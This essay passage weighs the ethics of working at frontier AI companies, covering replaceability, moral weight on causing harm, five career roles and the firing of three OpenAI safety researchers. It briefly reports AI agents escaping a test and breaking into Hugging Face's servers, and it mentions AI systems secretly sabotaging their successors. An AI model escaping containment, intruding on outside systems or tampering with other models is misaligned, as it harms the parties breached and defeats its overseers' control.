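The engineer has little to gain from this option, because they help build the dangerous system itself. The researcher has a better case, since misuse requires a decision by someone else and most readers may use the work well, whereas the arms trader knows that the customer is a murderer. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted anonymously thought it unacceptable on any moral view to publish capabilities advances while nobody has a plan for surviving AGI. Another thought that researchers can often limit the harm, perhaps entirely, by choosing carefully what to disclose, though such precautions can fail and may reduce the benefits for alignment.

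The third option is to give extra weight only to harm that people intend, as a goal or a means to one. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a philosophy blog post, credits this suggestion to David O'Brien. Shoppers don't intend the distant deaths they cause, and neither the engineer nor the researcher intends a catastrophe. Both would still have to count the possible harm in full, but without extra weight.

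But this solution cannot explain why it is wrong to run over one person to save five, because the driver on the path doesn't intend to kill anyone either. That judgement made the argument attractive. According to the blog post, such judgements probably depend mostly on how vivid the victim is. If so, the extra weight given to harm may have no good basis even when the victim is nearby.

### Risks that improve everyone's prospects

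A more promising solution is to stop giving harm extra weight when an action doesn't make anyone's prospects worse in advance. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends a version of this solution. This version permits the supermarket trip, because nobody can name a person whom the trip is more likely to harm than to help.

MacAskill and Mogensen object with another example. A town could buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival, yet they think the town shouldn't buy it. But most people accept a vaccination programme that saves many lives and occasionally kills someone through a rare reaction. The ambulance may seem worse mainly because its victim is so easy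 to picture.

If this solution is right, the moral argument adds little to the debate about extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so a paper that is more likely to prevent it than to cause it improves everyone's prospects. The researcher then needs only a positive expected value, as they would if causing harm were no worse than allowing it. The extra weight on causing harm would still apply to harms that fall on particular people. For example, a paper that slightly lowers the risk of extinction but makes it much easier to defraud old people could leave them worse off.

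The engineer's case depends on whether larger models improve everyone's prospects. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that, for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

But a gamble can be good for some people and bad for others. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone immediately and otherwise adds ten years to each life. Someone with ten years left would expect 0.8 × 20 = 16 years, a gain of six. A child with 75 years left would expect 0.8 × 85 = 68 years, a loss of seven. The AI would have to add nearly 19 years to each life for the child to break even.

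The engineer also needs to show that building superintelligence soon is better than building it later. Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if companies waited at least a few years to learn how to make it safe.

### If someone else would do it anyway

The engineer might reply that if they refuse, someone else will train the models. This is an appeal to replaceability, the extent to which another person would do the same work. 80,000 Hours once used the idea to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply.

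Suppose an engineer would bring dangerous AI forward by ten hours a year, and the next candidate would bring it forward by nine. If the next candidate would leave the field if rejected, hiring the engineer adds only one hour. That figure changes if the company might not find anyone else, or if the rejected candidate does similar work at another company.

| What happens to the job and the next candidate | What the engineer adds each year |
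|---|---|
| The next candidate would fill the job, and otherwise leaves the field | 1 hour |
| The same, but with a 30% chance that the job would stay empty | 3.7 hours |
| The next candidate would fill the job, and otherwise adds eight hours' progress elsewhere | 9 hours |

The same discount applies to safety jobs. If a safety researcher's work is worth ten hours of extra preparation a year and the next candidate's is worth nine, the researcher also adds between one and nine hours, depending on what would happen otherwise. Someone who discounts the harm of a job because they are replaceable must discount its benefits too. The discount can differ between jobs, and 80,000 Hours notes that safety roles at AI companies can be very hard to fill.

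Large donations need a much smaller discount for replaceability. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that whoever would otherwise have taken a donor's well-paid job would probably have given little to charity. Replaceability therefore favours the benchmark donor over both the engineer and the safety researcher.

80,000 Hours gives three replies to people who use replaceability to excuse harmful work at AI companies:

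- A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.
- High salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce, so an extra recruit increases the total amount of work done.
- Ordinary morality condemns doing harmful work even if it would happen anyway. It is wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman does.

In his paper, MacAskill challenges the last reply with a case in which Jim can save 19 prisoners by killing one who would otherwise die with them. Bernard Williams devised the case as part of an attack on utilitarianism, but even he thought Jim should probably kill the prisoner. MacAskill argues that someone may likewise work for an oil company to donate the salary if they do no more harm than their replacement would, because then nobody is worse off.

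An engineer who is better than the next candidate fails that condition, because everyone loses an hour of preparation. They could meet the condition by deliberately working badly. Oskar Schindler ran his munitions factories inefficiently while using the profits to save 1,200 Jewish workers from the Nazis, and people rightly admire him. An AI engineer who deliberately worked badly would have to deceive their employer without the excuse of an emergency like Schindler's.

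Williams also described George, who could take a job working on chemical weapons. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it, but Williams thought George's deep opposition to such weapons gave him a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill replies that many young people have no such commitments against the jobs open to them. However, someone who entered AI safety because they fear powerful AI probably does have such commitments.

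Companies appeal to replaceability too. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else will build it anyway. He would prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds it until people know how to do so safely. He still joined Anthropic, because he thinks the company probably does more good than harm and that some people can rightly work even for organisations that don't. He relies on what he calls a "reasonably strong intuition" for the moral part of that view. One commenter replied that his post read like a full justification for not working there.

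### Harmful jobs taken for later benefit

Some people take a capabilities job to gain skills and contacts that they plan to use for safety later. 80,000 Hours advises against jobs that directly cause significant harm, even if their overall effect looks positive. Such jobs may violate people's rights and can damage the worker's character and reputation. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do later, and there is usually a less harmful job that is nearly as useful.

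Moral uncertainty is a further reason for caution. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. Someone who finds that view convincing should still allow for the chance that it is wrong.

80,000 Hours makes exceptions for emergencies like Schindler's. When the benefits are between one and 100 times the harms, it suggests asking whether the harm is a means to the benefit, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If any answer is unfavourable, it is probably best to refuse. Most people have not consented to the risk of extinction from AI, so this test seems to rule out most jobs training larger models. But 80,000 Hours also accepts benefits of two to five times the harms when the harm is a side effect, which might permit some of these jobs.

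In its advice on AI companies, 80,000 Hours is wary of taking a harmful job for later benefit but thinks ruling it out would be too dogmatic. One of its anonymous experts thought the skills a junior employee gains probably do more good than their work does harm. That is plausible for someone whose contribution to AI progress is tiny, but whether the good outweighs the harm depends on what they do next.

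Suppose someone could start safety research now and do work worth nine hours of preparation a year for 13 years, a total of 117 hours. Or they could spend three years in a capabilities job, bringing AI forward by five hours a year, and then do safety research worth 15 hours a year for ten years. If they are certain to switch, the second path is worth 150 − 15 = 135 hours, which is more than 117, so the detour is worthwhile. Compared with starting now, it adds 33 hours of benefit and causes 15 hours of harm. That ratio of 2.2 is near the bottom of the range that 80,000 Hours accepts for side effects.

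If someone who starts in capabilities never switches to safety, their 13 years of work lose the world 65 hours. With an 80% chance of switching, the expected gain falls to 95 hours, less than if they had started in safety. Starting in capabilities is better only if they are at least 91% sure they will switch. People's views drift easily at frontier companies, so a new recruit has little basis for such confidence.

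## Choosing AI risk roles with a low chance of backfiring

Someone who can't be sure of leaving a harmful job later has to be careful about which job they take in the first place. AI risk careers differ so much that an average chance of backfiring is little help to a person comparing two offers. Five questions are more useful:

1. If the job goes well, what is its main effect?
2. Does its value depend on the employer behaving well?
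3. Who else can use what the person produces?
4. Would anyone notice a mistake, and could they undo it?
5. Could the person afford to leave?

In its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours suggests, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work if a primary effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI. This covers much more than research, because it thinks the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly help the company succeed.

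Job titles and company reputations don't reliably show whether a role reduces risk. An anonymous expert told 80,000 Hours that some companies with a bad reputation among safety researchers have teams that genuinely care about alignment, while some that talk a lot about safety have large teams speeding up capabilities. A candidate can ask the hiring manager what the team counted as its biggest success last year. They can also watch for changes to the job during hiring, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles.

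A candidate can test how much a job's value depends on the employer's conduct by imagining that the company behaves as its harshest critics expect, and asking what good the job would still do. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful AI systems from theft is good however irresponsible the company is, but that the same isn't true of working in its communications department. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but is still wary of any case for working there that relies on the company acting well even when that would cripple its business.

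Publishing spreads harm as well as benefit, because every company can use the results, whether they are a better way to detect deception or a trick that makes training cheaper. One of the anonymous experts would accept only jobs where the research stays secret, and wrote, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." Secrecy is a sensible default for ideas that make training more efficient, but it would be a mistake for safety tests, because outsiders could neither use the tests nor find their flaws.

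Mistakes are less dangerous when people notice them early. As with the two-stage career described earlier, the option to leave a harmful job helps only if the person learns that the job is harmful and can afford to go. Frontier companies pay well and often reward people for staying for at least the first few years. 80,000 Hours says some employees stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs". Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company the job involves assessing.

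### Five roles compared

The answers in this table are judgements about typical jobs, and a particular job could be much better or worse.

| Role | Main effect | Depends on a responsible employer? | Who else can use the output? | Can people notice and undo mistakes? | Is it easy to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer at a frontier company | More capable models, sooner | Almost entirely | Rivals, if methods leak or staff move | Hardly, since nobody can give back lost time | Hard, because of pay and shares |
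| Alignment researcher at a frontier company | Models that are safer and often more useful | Partly, but less if the team publishes | Other companies, for safety and for products | Failed experiments, yes; false confidence, rarely | Hard, because of pay and shares |
| Information security engineer at a frontier company | Models that are harder to steal or sabotage | Only a little | Other companies, if the engineer shares methods | Often, though some break-ins stay hidden | Fairly easy, because many industries need the skills |
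| Evaluator at a nonprofit or government institute | Better evidence about what models can do | Only for access to models | Governments, the public, and companies that train towards the test | Others can repeat a test, but may miss the same danger | Easier, with no company shares to lose |
| Policy advocate | Changes in law and public opinion | Not on an AI company, but on lawmakers | Allies, opponents and later governments | Slowly, because laws and grudges last | Financially easy, but a public reputation is hard to change |

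Pretraining engineers can do harm even when their work goes well, because it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner and may lead rivals to spend more to keep up. 80,000 Hours thinks training larger models on more data speeds up AI more than adapting finished models or building applications. The job makes sense only at a company so much more careful than its rivals that its success makes the world safer.

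An alignment researcher could be admired for work that later does harm. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky imagined a technique that fails after exciting people so much that they try it instead of another approach that would have worked.

In the worst case, a dangerous model passes an evaluator's test and the company then drops precautions that would have prevented a disaster. Evaluators can lower this risk by publishing, with each result, a list of the dangers their test can't detect.

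A policy advocate might win a law that lets only a few companies build the most powerful AI, and see it as the high point of their career. One of those companies, or the government that licenses them, could then use that AI to seize power.

Security work could also backfire. A group planning to seize power with AI would want excellent security, and strict rules about information make it harder for employees to warn anyone. Even so, security is probably the least likely of the five roles to backfire, because a stolen model is dangerous regardless of who built it.

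How much good the security engineer does depends on the kind of attack they prevent. Karnofsky points out that preventing theft at one company helps little while thieves can steal from its rivals, whereas preventing sabotage at one company helps even if its rivals remain unprotected. He adds that a company that can prove nobody has tampered with its models could win customers from companies that can't.

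An engineer who can choose between preventing theft and preventing sabotage should therefore usually choose preventing sabotage, which also guards against the risk that AI systems doing research will secretly tamper with their successors. But Karnofsky's argument assumes that the companies are equally advanced. If one is a year ahead, preventing theft there keeps the most dangerous model out of attackers' hands, even if every rival is insecure.

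### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours published its review of jobs at frontier AI companies in June 2023 and revised it in August 2024, because events at the companies had made it more concerned about these jobs. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks a frontier company is the best place for some people to work, but that some jobs there might be extremely harmful. It favours roles in safety research, governance, security and the policies that decide how a company releases its models. It advises people to avoid most other roles unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about the company's success. It has made small edits since then, but the recommendation was the same as of September 2026.

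For an earlier survey, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied:

- Three were opposed in almost every case.
- Four were cautious or thought it depended on the job.
- Three were broadly in favour.
- One defended only the kinds of safety research that also advance capabilities.

80,000 Hours chose people it knew disagreed, so these numbers don't show how common each view is in the field. The replies are also more than three years old, so they predate OpenAI breaking its promise to the Superalignment team and Anthropic loosening its safety policy.

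One of the opponents supported their view with arithmetic. Suppose an alignment problem would take 20 years to solve without AGI, or ten with an AGI to study, and humanity would survive for only five years after someone built one. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, but they would need ten years beforehand to do the other half. Anyone who brings AGI closer therefore uses up time that researchers need. The argument is sound if some problems take a fixed number of years however many people work on them, but it is much weaker if most of the useful work is impossible until nearly dangerous systems exist.

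The most unusual argument for taking a capabilities job was about trust. One expert thought that the risk depends mostly on whether the leading two to five companies can deal with each other honestly enough to agree on rules and enforce them. On this view, a capabilities job would be worthwhile if the person, without deceiving anyone, made one company 1% less inclined to expect betrayal by another, though 0.1% might be too little. The same expert said that people who can't judge whether they are having this effect should stay out of capabilities research. Hardly any junior engineer could have such an effect, let alone measure it, so the argument justifies very few of them taking these jobs.

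Seniority mattered to other respondents too. One expert would support taking a capabilities job as training if the person keeps friends who worry about AI and continues to read about the risks, but would support taking one to lobby for safety from inside only if the job was very senior. Another told students not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects make little difference.

### Refusing to join, and Carlsmith's reasons for joining

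Some critics of AI companies advise engineers never to work for an organisation that is trying to build AGI. They argue that such a company mainly speeds up AI progress, and that most of its safety research either improves the product or gives the company an excuse to continue. In their view, anyone good enough to get hired could already do useful research elsewhere, and so doesn't need the job as training. They also doubt that a new recruit could steer the company. The recruit would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, and then push against its commercial interests for long enough to make a difference.

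The point about training is convincing for experienced machine learning researchers, who can work at nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, at universities, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The claim about safety research is too sweeping, since internal tests helped stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. But refusing to join has a practical advantage, because someone who never joins can't gradually talk themselves into a capabilities job, as other safety-minded recruits have done.

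Carlsmith had heard these arguments and shared many of the critics' fears when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that investigated how dangerous AI might be. His new job was to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He thought his background suited the work and he would learn a lot from seeing frontier AI development up close.

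He gave two answers to people who think Anthropic does more harm than good. First, he said a frontier company can do some valuable things better than others can, such as studying alignment in the newest models and giving the public credible evidence of danger. The AI industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would do instead. Second, he said he knows people working on safety at institutions he trusts much less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

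Carlsmith also gave arguments against his choice. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would achieve little. He also accepted that he was adding to a concentration of safety researchers at one company, which could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company.

His job falls somewhere in the middle on the five tests. It mainly affects how models behave, not how capable they are, and Anthropic can revise the document if it finds mistakes. But the work is valuable only if the company trains its models to follow the document, even when doing so costs it money.

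### Choosing as if for many people

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes as another check that people choose as if they were deciding for a much wider range of people than themselves. He compares someone who calculates only their own marginal effect to an investor who plans to ride a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. Such an investor can easily misjudge what others will do, and each one who tries this makes the bubble bigger.

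Three of his reasons are that each choice helps set the field's norms, that other people copy it, and that underestimating one's influence is a worse mistake than overestimating it. He adds that a person who was right about the dangers of AI may be right about other things, so their work might matter more than their colleagues'. His last two reasons, which are more philosophical, are that people who reason alike tend to decide alike, and that many people have the moral intuition that they should act only in ways that everyone could.

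The test can reverse a decision. Suppose the first 20 people on a company's safety team each do 10 units of good through their research, and everyone after that does 2. Each of them also does 4 units of harm by making the company more attractive to recruits and investors. The first person to join does a net 6 units of good. But if 200 people reason the same way and join, together they do 560 units of good (200 + 360) and 800 units of harm, a net harm of 240.

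Ngo expects that people who applied the test would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit the harm it does, or to race because they see themselves as the good guys. He concedes that the test is blunt, particularly for people in unusual positions, but recommends applying it too often rather than too rarely.

One problem with the test is that its result depends on how people describe their choice. In the example, "join the safety team" fails, but "join if the team has fewer than 20 members" passes. The second rule is good if people can see how large the team is. But someone who wants the job can always describe their case narrowly enough to pass.

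People also have to decide who is similar to them. Karnofsky accepts this kind of reasoning about littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thought like him stopped. He and Carlsmith both deny that it applies to the AI race, because some companies intend to keep going regardless. They are right that refusing to join won't persuade those companies to stop. But Ngo's test still applies to other people who worry about AI, many of whom have joined frontier companies for the same few reasons.

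The people who pass the test may also get little recognition for it. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI and warned the public about the risks. Jan Kulveit replied that someone with even more integrity and foresight would never have joined OpenAI, and so would have struggled to get noticed.

### Safeguards

People who join a frontier company can take precautions, most of which are easier to arrange before they start. One is to write down the conditions under which they would leave and give a copy to a friend who will hold them to it. It is easy to check a condition such as "I will leave if I am moved to a team that trains larger models" or "if my team publishes nothing useful to other companies within 18 months". A promise to leave "if the company becomes irresponsible" is much easier to reinterpret.

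Carlsmith negotiated one of his conditions in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Some of the most important conditions are hard to write down. Karnofsky, quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's post, said that as head of an AI company he would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. He did not think he could name a test result that would settle the matter. Written conditions are therefore more useful for noticing that a job has gradually changed than for deciding what to do in a crisis.

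Savings make it possible to act on the conditions. Someone with a year's living costs in the bank who spends less than they earn can resign without first finding another job. Shares in the employer are harder to deal with. Commenters asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. He agreed that this was a conflict of interest but decided to take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and to keep reconsidering.

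An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their decisions. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. A different employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. Such a pledge reduces the personal temptation, but someone who hopes to give away a fortune still has a reason to want the share price to rise. People who judge whether models are safe have the strongest reason to refuse shares, because their verdicts can affect the price and outsiders need to be able to trust those verdicts.

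80,000 Hours' main advice to AI company employees is to stay in close contact with people outside the company who also want to reduce the risks, and to avoid a situation where everyone they talk to depends on the company for income. One of the anonymous experts was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend part of their careers at AI companies and part elsewhere, because each setting gives them a perspective the other lacks.

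Outside review works best before a project starts. Another expert advised people to discuss any project that might remove an obstacle to AGI, such as the cost of training large models, with others who can judge whether it is worthwhile. The reviewers should include someone willing to say no. However, confidentiality limits what employees can tell reviewers, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how serious a dispute over those limits can become.

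### The OpenAI dismissals and the limits of dissent

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By early October OpenAI had fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, who helped lead its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

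OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust". In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details.

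*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from each other's. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

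In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the working norms of the time and denied leaking to the press. They warned that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't released its evidence. Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken rules that managers had rarely enforced, and OpenAI may have enforced them because it disliked the researchers' work with outsiders. Whatever the reason, employees who see colleagues escorted out for talking to an evaluator, as Korbak says he was, may well become more cautious about talking to evaluators themselves. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026)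 reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI.

The case weakens one common argument for joining, that insiders can raise the alarm. An employee who raises it may get only one chance, since the company can dismiss them or cut off their access to sensitive work. Junior staff may never see the most important evidence, and someone who waits for clearer proof may wait too long. 80,000 Hours says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there.

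Employees can still make dissent safer by getting written permission before they share anything with an evaluator, and by asking for written confirmation of when their access to a system should end. These records might have helped settle some of the disagreement between OpenAI and the three researchers, though they would not have stopped the company from firing them. One of the anonymous experts advised spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, because colleagues take criticism more seriously from a high performer. This is good advice for persuading colleagues, but Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, and his experience suggests that strong performance offers little protection.

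### The cost of a safer role

Someone who wants to avoid doing harm can choose a role with little power to do it, but such a role may also have little power to do good. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a safer role, perhaps at a small nonprofit, has a 30% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 5% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. A riskier role at a frontier AI company has a 30% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 25% chance of causing 10,000 deaths.

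| Assumption | Value of the safer role | Value of the riskier role |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 250 lives | 500 lives |
| The chance of harm is three percentage points higher in both roles | 220 lives | 200 lives |
| Safeguards remove a fifth of the chance of harm in both roles | 260 lives | 1,000 lives |
| Harm counts double | 200 | −2,000 |

If the estimates are right, choosing the safer role gives up half the expected benefit. Safeguards add far more value in the riskier role, where they raise the expected number of lives saved from 500 to 1,000.

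But the riskier role loses its advantage if the chance of harm is three percentage points higher than estimated, an error people can easily make when they pick the most promising of several roles. It also loses its advantage if harm counts just over 10% more than an equal benefit, and many people would give harm much more extra weight than that. Both roles still do better than the benchmark donor, who saves about 70 lives, unless harm counts double, in which case only the safer role does.
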